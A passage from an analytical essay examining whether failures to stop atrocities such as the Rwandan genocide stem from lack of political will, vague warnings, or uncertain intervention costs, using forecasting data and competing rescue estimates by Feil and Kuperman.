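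The list may also change as events unfold. Post and colleagues apply their definition to American health-care reform, which at first needed 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. After the Democrats lost their sixtieth seat in early 2010, they passed the reform by having the House accept the Senate's bill and amending it through a budget procedure that avoided the 60-vote rule. An analyst who had fixed the sufficient set at 60 senators would have found too little political will shortly before the reform became law. Redrawing the set afterwards would mean fitting the measure to the outcome.

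Decision makers must also share an understanding of a problem that is on the formal agenda. Analysts can check this by comparing the terms officials use in public statements and counting how often prominent figures discuss the subject. In April 1994 they would have found American policymakers speaking of a civil war while aid groups spoke of genocide. But a vague warning would also leave officials disagreeing about the problem, so under this component, some failures of warning count as failures of will. Putting a problem on the agenda is also a kind of action. The Security Council's failure to put the war in Ethiopia on its formal agenda was part of the weak response that McLoughlin and colleagues wanted to explain, so it cannot also be evidence for the explanation.

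Post and colleagues regard the next component, commitment, as the core of political will and the hardest part to measure. They concede that it is often impossible to find out what someone really intends, and suggest looking at signals and influences instead. These include whether decision makers assign staff to analyse options, whether their public promises would be embarrassing to break, what their main supporters want, and what they stand to gain or lose. Staff assignments are especially useful evidence in atrocity cases because they would help distinguish officials who had looked for a workable option from those who called every option hopeless without checking.

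Leaders' incentives are a different kind of evidence, because they are a cause of commitment and not a sign of it. Suppose a researcher finds that a president had nothing to gain from acting, infers that his commitment was low, and then explains his inaction by his low commitment. The incentives alone explain the inaction, and the researcher has added an unobserved step between the two.

The last component is a solution that decision makers agree on and that could work. Post and colleagues include it to expose sham support, such as a government that sets up an anticorruption agency and gives it no money. They would look for funding, enforcement powers, and support from the people who must carry out the policy. By this standard, the Security Council's vote of 17 May 1994 to reinforce the UN force in Rwanda showed little political will, because ten weeks later hardly any of the reinforcements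 had arrived. That is a fair judgement of the vote, but it cannot explain why the troops were missing, because their absence is the evidence that will was lacking.

Requiring a workable solution also means that leaders with no good options lack political will by definition, however much they would sacrifice. Doubt about whether intervening would help, which is a rival explanation, then counts as a lack of will. Post and colleagues say that one could drop this requirement without destroying the definition. Dropping it would be better for research on atrocities.

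So the definition is only partly independent of action. Researchers can measure shared understanding and commitment mostly from evidence that predates a decision. But if enough decision makers are committed to a solution that works, and the resources are available, success is almost guaranteed. When a policy fails, one of the components was very probably missing, so "lack of political will" again fits nearly every failure.

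### Whitlock's scale of will

The question of political will kept coming up in Mark Whitlock's work on early warning. Practitioners told him that the warning systems worked fairly well technically, although they could not predict what would trigger violence, and that the main obstacle was outside governments' lack of will. He explains in the Geneva Graduate Institute interview *The role of political will in state responses to mass atrocity* (2024) that his doctoral thesis aimed to make what one professor called a "woolly" notion measurable.

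Whitlock describes political will along two dimensions, attention and valence, a psychological term for how favourable or unfavourable an attitude is. From these he builds a four-level scale of will, running from token to interventionist. A separate five-level scale ranks what states do. He applies both scales to the small national security teams that make these decisions with little time and much uncertainty.

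Two dimensions help separate cases that a single scale would confuse. The American staff officers who could not name Rwanda's two main groups were paying too little attention to be for or against the victims. Russia paid close attention to Syria and opposed action against Assad. Both could score low on a single scale of willingness, but a good briefing might change the officers' stance and would not change Russia's.

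Separate scales for will and response are necessary to avoid circularity, but not enough. If a researcher rated a government's will as interventionist because it had intervened, will and response would match perfectly, since she would have measured the same thing twice. She could avoid this by counting how often senior officials met about a crisis before deciding, and by noting which options each favoured. In the interview, Whitlock does not explain what evidence he uses to place a government at one level or another. His conclusion that will explains much of the variation in how states respond therefore can't be taken as an answer to the charge of circular evidence.

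Whitlock tests the idea on American policy in Libya and Syria. Using a method that goes back to the philosopher John Stuart Mill, he looks for a factor that rises and falls with the outcome. The pair is well chosen in some respects. The same president faced both crises, and both began in 2011, so a change of leader or era cannot explain why the United States helped to bomb Gaddafi's forces but did nothing comparable against Assad's. Whitlock finds that differences in political will account for much of the difference in response.

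But Libya and Syria differed in more than political will. Only the operation in Libya had a UN mandate, which makes intervening diplomatically easier, and only Assad had a powerful ally. Someone who thinks the difficulty and risk of intervening explain the difference could therefore cite the same two cases.

Whitlock's account of how will leads to action raises a further difficulty. He told the Geneva Graduate Institute that governments look for like-minded partners, and that a coalition makes them less likely to be left carrying the burden alone. It also reduces the political risk at home. If American officials first wanted to intervene in Libya and then gathered partners, their will helps to explain the coalition. If the partners came first and reduced the burden and risk enough for officials to consider intervening, the will was partly a result of the coalition. Dated records of who proposed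 what could settle the order of events, which cannot be inferred from the fact that will and response varied together.

### Dispositions and patterns of choice

Defenders of the political will explanation can reply that many good explanations have the same form. In a 1673 play by Molière, a would-be doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. This was written as a joke, but it does imply that the opium, not the patient's tiredness, caused the sleep. "The glass broke because it was fragile" is more useful, because it implies that a steel cup would have survived the same knock and that this kind of glass will break again if someone knocks it.

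"B did not act because it lacked the will" can be informative in the same way. It implies that a government that cared more would have acted on the same warning with the same options, and that B will turn down other chances to save foreigners when they require sacrifices. Both claims could turn out false, so the explanation is not necessarily circular. But it needs support from B's behaviour in other cases, just as we know that glass is fragile because many glasses have broken.

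Economists often infer people's preferences from a series of choices, and the decision rule could be used to do the same for governments. Suppose the risk is 30% and each measure would avert half the harm. If a government refuses a measure that costs 10, we learn only that 0.3 × 0.5 × H is less than 10, so H is below about 67. If it also refuses a measure that costs 1, H must be below about 7. We can therefore infer much more about a government's concern from its refusal of low-cost measures than from its refusal to send an army.

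The calculation depends on knowing what officials believed, however. If they thought the cheap measure would avert only 1% of the harm, their refusal shows only that H is below about 333, which would be true even of government A in the earlier example. For this reason, the refusal to jam Rwandan radio is hard to use as evidence. The American lobbying against the UN force is better evidence, since refraining would have required very little of the United States, unless officials feared that peacekeepers who stayed would draw the country in later.

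An essay in The New York Review of Books applies this reasoning to the long American record of refusing to take risks to stop genocide. Inferring a preference from this record is not circular if researchers use earlier cases to predict later ones. Someone who had studied the American response to Cambodia and to the killing of Iraqi Kurds could have predicted in 1993 that Washington would do little about a genocide in Rwanda.

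Such a prediction would have been right, but it does not show which term in the decision rule stayed constant. A government will behave consistently if it cares little about foreigners, if it always underestimates what intervention can achieve, or if its officials always expect punishment for a failed operation.

Whether the evidence for a lack of political will is circular therefore depends on the case. US officials' reasons during the Rwandan genocide are on record, as are those of the diplomats who kept quiet about Darfur, so the objection fails in both cases. It holds against the claim that the Security Council lacked political will over Ethiopia, because the main evidence for that claim is the Council's inaction.

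### Whether a true explanation can be too shallow

The complaint that talk of political will is unproductive comes largely from development aid, where people use the phrase to explain why reforms fail. The Developmental Leadership Program calls it "a turn of phrase masquerading as an explanation". The British government note quotes Marquette, who compares it to a resigned shrug that ends a difficult conversation. Oxfam's *Why demanding 'political will' is lazy and unproductive* adds that it excuses people from asking what is driving or blocking a reform. On atrocities, War on the Rocks' *Beyond 'Do Something'* argues that Rwanda has become a parable in which failing to intervene leads to mass death, and that both the story and its lesson are incomplete. People who learn only that leaders needed more political will still don't know what those leaders should have done.

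Evans tries to be more helpful by dividing the task of building political will into four parts. People who matter must know about the problem, they must be concerned enough to act, there must be a process for turning concern into action, and someone must lead. He thinks lack of knowledge is seldom the real obstacle. Bill Clinton said in Kigali in 1998 that people like him had not fully appreciated the speed of the genocide. But the CIA's daily intelligence briefing, which went to the president and hundreds of senior officials, had covered Rwanda almost every day. So the information reached the White House, but Clinton may not have read it or grasped what it meant.

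Evans makes specific proposals, which go further than a complaint about political will. On concern, he advises campaigners to find arguments that leaders can use to defend a decision, and he thinks moral arguments will rarely be enough alone. He believes George W. Bush took an unusual interest in Sudan because the conflict mattered to conservative Christian groups. On process, he wants governments to appoint officials to work full-time on tracking atrocity risks and proposing responses, and to keep civilian and military teams ready to deploy.

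Evans defines "political will" so broadly that it covers almost everything. Its elements include the belief that outside action would make a difference and an institutional process for producing workable options. In terms of the decision rule, his definition includes the estimate of e and the way an organisation decides, as well as H. Doubts about intervention and risk-averse institutions then count as forms of a lack of will rather than competing explanations. Under this definition, a lack of political will would explain almost any avoidable failure. The charge of circular definition therefore applies fully to Evans's account, although the charge of shallowness does not.

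Woocher, who published an article called *Deconstructing Political Will* in 2001, calls repeated appeals to mobilise political will "manifestly inadequate" in *Preventing Violent Conflict* (2009) and names the obstacles separately. Leaders give little weight to harm to people far away. Politicians who face an election every two or four years are reluctant to accept a burden now to avoid a larger one at some uncertain date. They are also busy with crises that have already begun, and prevention rarely produces results they can show to voters. Only the first of these obstacles is a lack of concern for the victims, and a campaign to increase concern would do little about the others.

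Woocher also suggests that more systematic assessments of conflict risk could push decision makers toward prevention even if their basic political motives stayed the same. He presents no evidence that this has worked. But the logic is sound, since the example of the two governments shows that behaviour can change while motives do not. Even if B gives the victims a weight of only 40, it will act if a partner pays half the cost, because 6 is more than 5. B's low concern would still explain its earlier inaction, but the easiest remedy would be to share the cost.

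Sharing the cost is difficult for reasons that have little to do with any one government's will. The British note, *Understanding Change as Politics not Political Will*, recommends treating inaction as a collective action problem, in which people fail to act together even though all would gain from it. Suppose a peacekeeping force costs 10, and each of five governments values what the force would achieve at 4. No government will pay for it alone. If they split the cost, each pays 2 for something it values at 4, so all five gain. But each would gain more if the other four paid, and if they all hold back there is no force. It makes little sense to ask which of the five lacked political will, since each would have paid its share if it had been sure the others would too.

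Power's version of the political will explanation avoids this shallowness because she traces leaders' unwillingness to the lack of any political penalty for standing by. An observer can look for that penalty in elections and in Congress before a crisis, without knowing how the leader will respond. Her explanation also gives campaigners something specific to try to change. But once an account includes this cause, saying that leaders "lacked political will" adds very little.

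## The case that warnings were too vague to act on

Blaming a lack of political will assumes that leaders received a usable warning. Christoph Meyer, a political scientist at King's College London, began to doubt this because journalists covering disasters so often claimed that people in power had disregarded good warnings. He wondered whether officials could have ignored the warnings completely if they were really so plentiful and timely. According to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), he assembled a research team to find out.

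*Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* (Meyer, Otto and colleagues, 2010) proposed treating the gap between warning and action as a problem of persuasion. *Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) applied this idea to the conflicts in Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. It looked at how warnings fared in the American, British and German governments and in the UN, the EU and the OSCE (a European security organisation). It also compared warnings from insiders, such as diplomats and intelligence analysts, with those from journalists and NGOs.

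### What counts as a warning

The book's theory chapter, *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (2019), treats a warning as a mix of claims about knowledge (what is likely to happen), relevance (why the recipient should care) and action (what the recipient could do). Dallaire's January cable had something of each: the informant's account of a plot, the threat to Belgian peacekeepers, and the planned raid on the arms cache. Ndiaye's August 1993 report concerned killings that had already happened. It left readers to infer that more were coming, which makes it closer to what Meyer and colleagues call an indication.

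They also object to judging a warning only by whether it led to effective prevention, so they ask whether it got officials to pay more attention, change their attitudes or start mobilising. Otherwise their explanation would be circular, because the only evidence that a warning was unpersuasive would be that nobody acted on it.

*(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), a chapter on Rwanda, re-examines the sources that earlier writers had cited as warnings. It finds that most contained no warning and that they gave a more ambiguous picture than those writers had claimed. The concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), extends the criticism to research on conflict prevention in general, which it argues has counted too many warnings and exaggerated how persuasive they were. Most analysts' reports on foreign countries were not clearly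 presented as warnings. Their writers hedged heavily or buried the warning in routine reporting.

Retellings can also make a warning sound stronger than it was. According to *Early Warning*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, the UN refused to let Dallaire confiscate 500,000 machetes, but the cache described in his cable held at least 135 weapons. The entry also claims that he warned of a plan to exterminate the Tutsi, but the cable reported one informant's suspicion of such a plan.

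But the same entry cites a much clearer document, in which the Belgian ambassador to Rwanda told his government in 1992 that Hutu extremists were "planning the extermination of the Tutsi". Officials can have a strong warning even when most of the supposed warnings are weak, and a government needs only one. The number of weak warnings matters if they made the strong one harder to notice, because an official who receives twenty alarming reports, only one of them a real warning, has to work out which one it is.

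Meyer and colleagues conclude that six factors do most to explain whether a warning persuades:

- how difficult the particular case is to diagnose
- how much the recipients have at stake politically in the country
- the abilities and credibility of the insiders who warn
- how engaged a small group of highly credible outsiders is
- how many other problems compete for attention
- the policy biases that officials already have

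Only some of these concern the warning or the person giving it. Political stakes, competing problems and policy biases concern the recipient, and political stakes come close to what Power means when she says that leaders saw no reason to spend political capital. The book therefore supports the view that warnings were too vague less strongly than its criticism of earlier research suggests. On Rwanda, Meyer and colleagues conclude that communicating warnings persuasively was as much of a problem as the will and ability to respond. Georgia and Ukraine involved wars between states, where the stakes for Western governments were larger and the signs to look for were different, so findings from those cases may not apply to massacres.

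A clear warning may also prompt action by making inaction riskier for the leader who receives it. Meyer argues that others can hold decision-makers accountable for rejecting a clear claim from a trustworthy source. In the decision rule, this raises B, the political damage from having stood by. A leader who received a vague warning can later use its vagueness as an excuse.

### What the warnings about Rwanda said

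Adelman and Suhrke (1996) examined the Rwandan warnings in *Early Warning and Conflict Management*, written for a joint evaluation by donor governments, UN agencies and relief organisations. The table below draws on that study, on their shorter version, *Early Warning and Response*, on the Encyclopedia.com entry, and on a French cable in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Warnings of Catastrophe*.

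| Date | Sender and recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|
| October 1990 | French ambassador, to Paris | An attempt to restore Tutsi rule could lead to the "physical elimination" of 500,000 to 700,000 Tutsi |
| 1992 | Belgian ambassador, to Brussels | Hutu extremists are planning to exterminate the Tutsi |
| Early 1993 | France, to the Security Council | Massacres are a real possibility |
| 1993 | An international human rights inquiry and the UN's own investigator, in published reports | Past killings of Tutsi were genocidal, and the authorities were deeply involved |
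| January 1994 | Dallaire, to UN Headquarters | Militia leaders plan to drive out the UN force, restart the war and kill Tutsi in the capital |
| Early 1994 | UNAMIR's unofficial intelligence unit, to New York and the Belgian military | Militias are training, hiding arms and planning violence |

Adelman and Suhrke call the January warnings unequivocal, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that the warnings were vague. They also conclude that almost nobody anticipated genocide on the scale that took place. Earlier massacres of Tutsi had mostly killed hundreds or thousands of people, and observers commonly explained the violence after 1990 as a by-product of the civil war. The French ambassador had thought hundreds of thousands might die, but only if someone tried to restore Tutsi rule.

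The decision rule shows how much misjudging scale can matter. Suppose officials in early 1994 were certain that a massacre would kill 2,000 people. If they had also allowed a 2% chance of 800,000 deaths, that would have added 16,000 expected deaths, eight times as many as the massacre. Planning only for the most likely outcome would have left out most of the expected harm. Officials therefore had reason to take the January cable very seriously even if they thought it had only a small chance of being right about extermination.

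Adelman and Suhrke think officials could have combined the available information and concluded that genocide might occur, and that it might be far larger than earlier massacres. Nobody did this analysis. The UN kept its human rights monitoring separate from the departments that followed political and military events, and nobody in the UN or the NGOs connected human rights reports to an account of where the conflict was heading. On this evidence, the warnings were vague less because of the people who sent them than because nobody had the job of putting them together.

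The word "genocide" also caused confusion. Killing 300 people can meet the legal definition, but most people associate the word with hundreds of thousands of deaths. In a passage Woocher quotes, Adelman and Suhrke point out that if the killing of 300 Tutsi already counts as genocide, a warning of genocide may signal only a few hundred more deaths. Human rights investigators who applied the term to small massacres may have been legally correct and still have made it much less effective as a warning of larger killings.

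The word "genocide" must still have had legal force in 1994, or American officials would have had less reason to avoid it. But it no longer conveyed how many people might die. An estimate would have done that better, such as "this plan could kill most of the Tutsi in Kigali within a week".

Adelman and Suhrke also list, among the causes of the failure, a tendency of several key actors to deny that genocide was possible, because facing it might have required them to change course. If so, the warnings looked unconvincing partly because officials did not want to be convinced. Power makes a similar argument about officials who called intervention futile. One could test this explanation by checking how the same officials treated intelligence of similar quality that required nothing of them. UN headquarters doubted the information in the cable enough to forbid a raid, but trusted it enough to have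 UNAMIR's leaders confront the president with it and brief three ambassadors. That looks more like caution about acting than disbelief, although confronting the president also required less confidence than a raid.

### How hindsight makes warnings look clearer

Some people who were in Rwanda at the time disagree with Meyer and colleagues. Good Authority's *What did the Clinton administration know about Rwanda?* (2015) blames a lack of political will, and its writer, who lived there before the genocide, remembers ample warnings that violence was approaching. The first lesson in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Lessons of the Rwandan Genocide* (2014) is that the problem is early action, not early warning.

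Hindsight bias is a reason to be careful with such judgements. Woocher cites the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who showed in 1975 that knowing an outcome changes how people judge events that were uncertain beforehand. In February 1994, Dallaire wrote that any spark could have "catastrophic consequences". A reader who knows about the genocide will struggle to read this as anything but a forecast of it, but an official reading the message that month could reasonably have thought it meant that the civil war would resume.

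Even without hindsight bias, researchers who study only genocides would overestimate how informative the warnings were. After a genocide, researchers search the archives for anything that pointed to it. Few search the files on countries where no massacre followed, so they rarely learn how many equally alarming messages turned out to be wrong.

### Harff's model as a test of usefulness

Harff's model is helpful here because her data include the wars and regime collapses that were not followed by mass killing. Six features raised the risk: an earlier genocide, greater recent political upheaval, rulers with an exclusionary ideology, autocracy, rulers from an ethnic minority, and little openness to trade.

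Harff reported an accuracy of 74%, but only 35 of the 126 cases led to mass killing, so a forecaster who always predicted "no genocide" would have been right in the other 91 (72%) while missing every genocide. Woocher's recount is therefore more informative than the overall accuracy. It found mass killing in 26 of the 51 flagged cases (51%) and 9 of the 75 others (12%).

The recount also shows that studying only genocides can make the warnings look more reliable than they were. A researcher who did this would find that the model had flagged 26 out of 35 genocides, or 74%, and might conclude that governments usually had a warning. An official who received the flags at the time would have seen 51 of them, and almost half would have been false alarms. The official needs to know how often a genocide will follow a warning, which the 74% figure doesn't measure.

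Whether a 51% warning is good enough depends on the decision threshold. Suppose again that the harm has a weight of 100 and that acting averts half of it. Acting is then worth 50 in each case where mass killing would otherwise follow, and nothing in the others. The table shows the total net benefit over all 126 cases.

| Cost of acting once | Decision threshold | Act in all 126 cases | Act only in the 51 flagged cases |
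|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 1,120 | 1,045 |
| 10 | 20% | 490 | 790 |
| 20 | 40% | −770 | 280 |
| 30 | 60% | −2,030 | −230 |

With a threshold below 12%, a government should act in every case and has no use for the model. Above 51%, it should never act on the model alone. In between, the model helps a great deal. At a cost of 20, for example, following the model's flags gains 280 compared with never acting, while acting in every case would be a serious mistake. Imperfect warnings are therefore good enough for a government with moderately cheap options, but too weak for one whose only option is to send an army at great expense.

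Vagueness and political will are also difficult to separate here. Suppose leaders give the burden of acting a weight of 10, and acting would avert half the harm. A leader who gives the harm a weight of 100 has a threshold of 10 ÷ 50, or 20%, and can act on a flag. A leader who gives it a weight of 30 has a threshold of 10 ÷ 15, or 67%, and can't. The second leader could honestly complain that the warning was too uncertain to act on, and he would be right, but only because he cares less about the victims. A complaint about vague warnings is much stronger evidence against the political will explanation if a leader who cared a great deal would have made it too.

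Woocher also faults the model for revealing little about place, time and victims. In January 2004, Harff presented a watch list that included Sudan but named southerners and the Nuba as the possible targets, although violent clashes had begun in Darfur in early 2003. A government relying on the list would have looked at the wrong part of the country, but this cannot excuse the governments that, as Kapila discovered, already had extensive intelligence about Darfur. Harff's analysis of February 2005 used old data, from 2002 and 2003. The model also handled sudden political change poorly. After the 2003 invasion, Iraq went from having all six risk factors to having three, just as violence there was growing.

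Most of the six risk factors are also difficult for outsiders to change. A country's past genocides are fixed, and foreign governments have few ways to alter a regime's ideology or ethnic composition short of removing it. The model can help a government identify which countries to watch but offers little guidance on what to do there, so it provides what Meyer and colleagues call a knowledge claim without an action claim.

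### The current forecasts

The nearest successor to Harff's lists is the annual ranking by the Early Warning Project, which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum runs with Dartmouth College. It ranks countries by their risk of a new mass killing, defined as armed groups deliberately killing at least 1,000 civilians of a particular group within a year, in the country where killers and victims both live. The project has fixed two of the weaknesses that Woocher, now research director at the museum's centre for genocide prevention, found in Harff's work. It covers countries at peace as well as those at war, and its researchers test the model on years later than those they used to build it.

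The latest list, *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, was published in December 2025 and ranks Myanmar, Chad, Sudan and India at the top. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* gives India's estimated risk for 2025 and 2026 as 7.5%, the highest of any country without an ongoing mass killing. The estimates use data from 2024 and were published when almost half of the forecast period had passed.

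*Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) reports that about two of every three countries with a new mass killing were among the Early Warning Project's top 30 for the year. The project's *Methodology* traces the details to a 2020 analysis. This figure measures how often a mass killing was preceded by a warning, but an official deciding whether to act needs to know how often a warning is followed by a mass killing.

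The official's percentage can be estimated from the 2024–25 edition. The average estimated risk over two years was 1.6%, which implies 2.7 new mass killings across 168 countries. If two thirds of them, or 1.8, happen in the top 30, about 6% of the listed countries will have one. Past mass killings were more frequent, beginning in 1.4% of countries a year, or about 2.8% over two years, which would raise the figure to about 10%. The list is informative, because a listed country is around nine times as likely as an unlisted one to have a new mass killing, but at least nine in ten listed countries will not have one during the two years.

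This is much lower than Harff's 51%, mainly because the questions differ. Harff's cases were already in a war or regime collapse, while the Early Warning Project covers nearly every country and estimates risk over the next two years. If an action would avert half of a harm weighted at 100, a 6% risk justifies a downside of up to 3 on the same scale, and India's 7.5% justifies up to 3.75. That is enough for more analysis or some quiet diplomacy, but not for anything drastic. The project describes the ranking as a starting point for discussion.

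Forecasters do somewhat better at predicting where violence will be worst. According to ReliefWeb (2025), a Norwegian-led forecasting model called VIEWS predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. But wars tend to continue, so predicting heavy fighting where there is already fighting is easier than predicting a massacre in a country at peace.

### Responses that need no confident warning

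These figures strengthen George and Holl's objection that some useful responses require so little of a government that a weak warning can justify them. They add that governments have also failed to act on crises they fully anticipated, and better forecasts could not have changed that.

Planning an intervention can be worthwhile even when an atrocity is unlikely. Suppose that intervening after the killing starts costs 10 and averts a quarter of a harm of 100, for a net gain of 15. With a plan made beforehand, the same force would avert half of the harm, for a net gain of 40. The plan is then worth 25 if the atrocity happens, so if it costs 0.5 to prepare, it is worth preparing at any risk above 2%. A government that still refuses to plan must think the risk is tiny, think that planning would make no difference, or expect to stay out whatever happens. The last of these is a lack of will, which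 a better warning would not change.

Adelman and Suhrke found that UN headquarters questioned the January information and did not prepare for the worst case. If the peace agreement collapsed, the UN's only plan was to withdraw. Uncertainty about an informant is a poor reason not to prepare, because contingency plans are meant for uncertain situations. In their defense, officials had many countries to watch. Planning for thirty would take thirty times the resources of planning for one, and most of the plans would go unused. But UNAMIR was already in Rwanda, its commander had sent a detailed warning, and far fewer than thirty other places urgently needed a plan.

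Some useful responses require no forecast because they answer something that has already happened. In February 1994, government soldiers murdered a moderate Hutu minister, according to an encyclopedia of world problems by the UIA, an organisation that documents international associations. It quotes Alison Des Forges, a consultant to Human Rights Watch, as saying that the extremists "saw they could get away with" such violence, which encouraged them to go ahead with the larger operation. Foreign governments could have punished the murder without judging whether genocide was coming.

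Evidence from crises that governments anticipated supports the same conclusion. In 2007, Woocher argued that atrocity forecasting was less advanced than most analysts thought. In the latest assessment, he wrote that warnings about cases such as the Rohingya in Burma, South Sudan and Ethiopia had "simply not prompted enough early action". Meyer and colleagues could reply that a warning may never reach the right official in a persuasive form. That is a fair reply for a statistical ranking or an NGO report, but it is much harder to defend when officials received and believed precise warnings and still did not act.

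Donors to Rwanda in 1993 had the information but hesitated for another reason. The international human rights inquiry had recommended making aid depend on an end to the abuses, and only Canada did so, even in part. Adelman and Suhrke report that some governments were indifferent. Others were concerned about the killings but kept giving aid because they thought the peace talks needed their support and hoped that the new government would end the abuses. These donors already had a clear enough warning but lacked a reason to believe that cutting aid would protect the Tutsi, which Adelman and Suhrke themselves consider debatable.

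## The case that the costs and effects of intervening were unclear

A leader deciding whether to send troops can be in the same position as Rwanda's donors in 1993. He may think a massacre is likely and care about the victims, yet not know what would work, how many soldiers it would take, how many of them would die, or how the operation would end. In the decision rule, p and H are high, but he has to guess e and C.

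SIPRI's *Humanitarian Military Intervention* argues that decision makers can justify intervening only when they are reasonably sure that it will do more good than harm. It estimates the lives saved by 17 military operations of the 1990s and finds that some succeeded and others failed. Its standard is stricter than the decision rule, which allows a leader to attempt an operation that will probably fail, as long as success would save enough people.

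### Two reconstructions of a rescue in Rwanda

Dallaire said at the time that with enough troops and the right mandate he could have prevented most of the killing. In 1997 a panel of senior officers met at Georgetown University to examine that claim. *Preventing Genocide* (Feil 1998), a US Army colonel's report on the panel's results, concluded that a modern force of 5,000, drawn mainly from one country and sent between 7 and 21 April 1994, could have stemmed the violence in the capital and prevented its spread to the countryside.

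Dallaire's plan used five battalions. Two would fly into Kigali and secure it while special forces silenced the extremist radio stations. A third would drive south from Uganda through the east of the country, and the last two would secure the northwest and west. Some of the panel wanted the whole force to arrive at once and stop all violence, including the RPF's advance. Feil thought a reinforced brigade of the US 101st Airborne Division could carry out the intervention and would need 90 to 100 flights to get there.

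The political scientist Alan Kuperman reached a much bleaker result. According to Kuperman, in *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention*, an intervention ordered as soon as Western leaders knew of a nationwide genocide would have saved at most a quarter of the 500,000 Tutsi who died. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. President Clinton could not have known that the genocide was nationwide until about 20 April.
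2. Stopping it everywhere would have taken about 15,000 troops, with 26,550 tons of equipment.
3. Aircraft could have delivered at best 800 tons a day to the region's few airfields, so the airlift alone would have lasted 33 days.
4. The first troops could have secured Kigali within about two weeks, but large-scale killing in the countryside would have continued until some time between 15 and 25 May.
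5. By then about 275,000 Tutsi would still have been alive. In the event 150,000 survived, so the gain is 125,000 lives.

Kuperman also estimated the effects of two smaller operations. A force of 6,000 that stayed out of the areas where the two armies were fighting could have saved about 100,000 people. Air power alone, operating from neighbouring countries, might have saved 75,000.

### Where the two estimates diverge

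The likely effect of intervening depends most on the pace of the killing. Feil's plan assumes that troops arriving by 21 April could have kept the violence from spreading. Kuperman finds that it began almost immediately in most of the country, and that about 250,000 Tutsi were dead by that date. Des Forges (2000), in *Shame; Rationalizing Western Apathy on Rwanda*, accused him of exaggerating the speed. He replied that, according to her own book, the killers slew "hundreds of thousands of Tutsi" within two weeks, and his argument on this point is stronger.

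Kuperman estimates that ending the killing on 21 April would have saved about 250,000 people, compared with about 150,000 in late April and 125,000 in the second half of May. A force would therefore have had to arrive very early to achieve most of the benefit. He calculates that even a light brigade ordered on 10 April, the day Dallaire asked for 5,000 more troops, could hardly have begun major operations before 20 April.

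Kuperman and Des Forges also disagree about when Washington knew. Kuperman relies on public information. On 18 April the New York Times was still reporting 20,000 deaths, about a tenth of the real number, and Des Forges herself did not raise the prospect of genocide in a newspaper article of 17 April. Des Forges counters that a State Department briefing on 8 April shows officials knew that soldiers were killing Tutsi and that the violence had spread beyond Kigali. She adds that a CIA study three months earlier had projected half a million deaths. Kuperman answers that this was the worst of three scenarios in a low-level paper. But he had to guess what US intelligence reports contained, because they were still classified, and the diplomatic reporting that Power later described supports Des Forges's earlier date.

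For the largest operation, the date of the order matters less than either of them suggests. If Clinton had ordered the 15,000 troops in on 8 April, they would have ended the killing in early to mid-May. By Kuperman's figures, that would have saved at most 25,000 more people than an order on 20 April, because most of the victims died before troops sent on either date could have reached the countryside. For a small, fast force, the same twelve days could have determined whether it arrived before or after most of the massacres.

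Clinton also did not need to know that a genocide was under way before acting. Suppose that on 8 April he had thought it 50% likely, and that a brigade sent that day would have averted half the harm. The expected benefit, 0.5 × 0.5, is the same as that of waiting until he was certain and then averting a quarter, and the brigade would have been a third of the size of the force needed later.

Estimates of the necessary force vary as much as estimates of the benefit. Feil proposed 5,000 soldiers, another estimate was 15,000, and *Bill Clinton May Be Sorry, but the President Made the Right Choice*, a Los Angeles Times opinion piece, put the requirement at 38,000 or more. Kuperman objects that Feil's force would have left about 1,000 soldiers to police Kigali, or three for every thousand residents. In the countryside, commanders would have had to leave most areas unprotected or spread their soldiers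 dangerously thin.

The killers' reaction to an intervention is the hardest thing to estimate. One member of Feil's panel, who had been in Rwanda, observed that nobody challenged the well-armed troops who evacuated foreigners in April, or the French force that arrived in June. He thought the genocide began in earnest only once the extremists sensed that the world would not respond. Reason reports Des Forges's argument that Rwanda was so centralised, and its leaders so sensitive to foreign pressure, that fairly few troops in the capital could have deterred killing elsewhere. She cites two occasions when angry phone calls from foreign governments stopped attacks on Tutsi sheltering in a Kigali hotel.

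Kuperman thinks that announcing an intervention would have sped up the killing, as the militias rushed to finish and eliminate witnesses. They did this ahead of the RPF's advance, and the ringleaders even spread false reports of a Western intervention to hurry the killers. Yet he also finds that the killers generally avoided large massacres where foreigners were watching. Both can be true if foreign soldiers protect people near them while news of their coming endangers everyone else. In that case, deterrence in Kigali would be weak evidence of what would have happened in the villages, where 95% of Rwandans lived.

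Even Feil's panel did not claim that intervention would end well. The RPF was winning and had little reason to accept a ceasefire. Most of the killing took place behind government lines, so a force that acted only to stop the genocide would have seemed to be fighting for the RPF. One panellist warned that troops can bring stability for a time but "cannot produce normalcy".

### Both estimates in the decision rule

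Feil does not say how many people his force would have saved. If it had ended the killing by 21 April, e would be 0.5 on Kuperman's death count, against 0.25 and 0.2 for Kuperman's two ground operations. To compare the plans, suppose the harm has a weight of 100 and every thousand troops adds 1 to the cost. These weights are invented, but the ratios between the plans come from Feil and Kuperman.

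| Plan | Troops | e | C | Threshold | Threshold if C doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feil, early force | 5,000 | 0.50 | 5 | 10% | 20% |
| Kuperman, limited force | 6,000 | 0.20 | 6 | 30% | 60% |
| Kuperman, full force | 15,000 | 0.25 | 15 | 60% | Never |

Two leaders who cared equally about the Tutsi and read the same warning could thus have disagreed about whether to act. At a risk of 20%, a leader who agreed with Feil would have intervened, while one who agreed with Kuperman would not have. This is the best argument that unclear effects, rather than a lack of will, can explain inaction before 6 April.

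This argument is much weaker for late April, when p was close to 100%. At the original costs, all three plans are worth carrying out. The limited force is the better of Kuperman's two plans, because the larger plan's extra 9,000 troops would avert only another 5% of the harm. So even on his pessimistic figures, a leader who gave the victims this much weight should have sent troops. Kuperman does not dispute this, and wrote in his reply to Des Forges that the West could have saved up to 125,000 people with sufficient will.

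### How Somalia changed the expected cost

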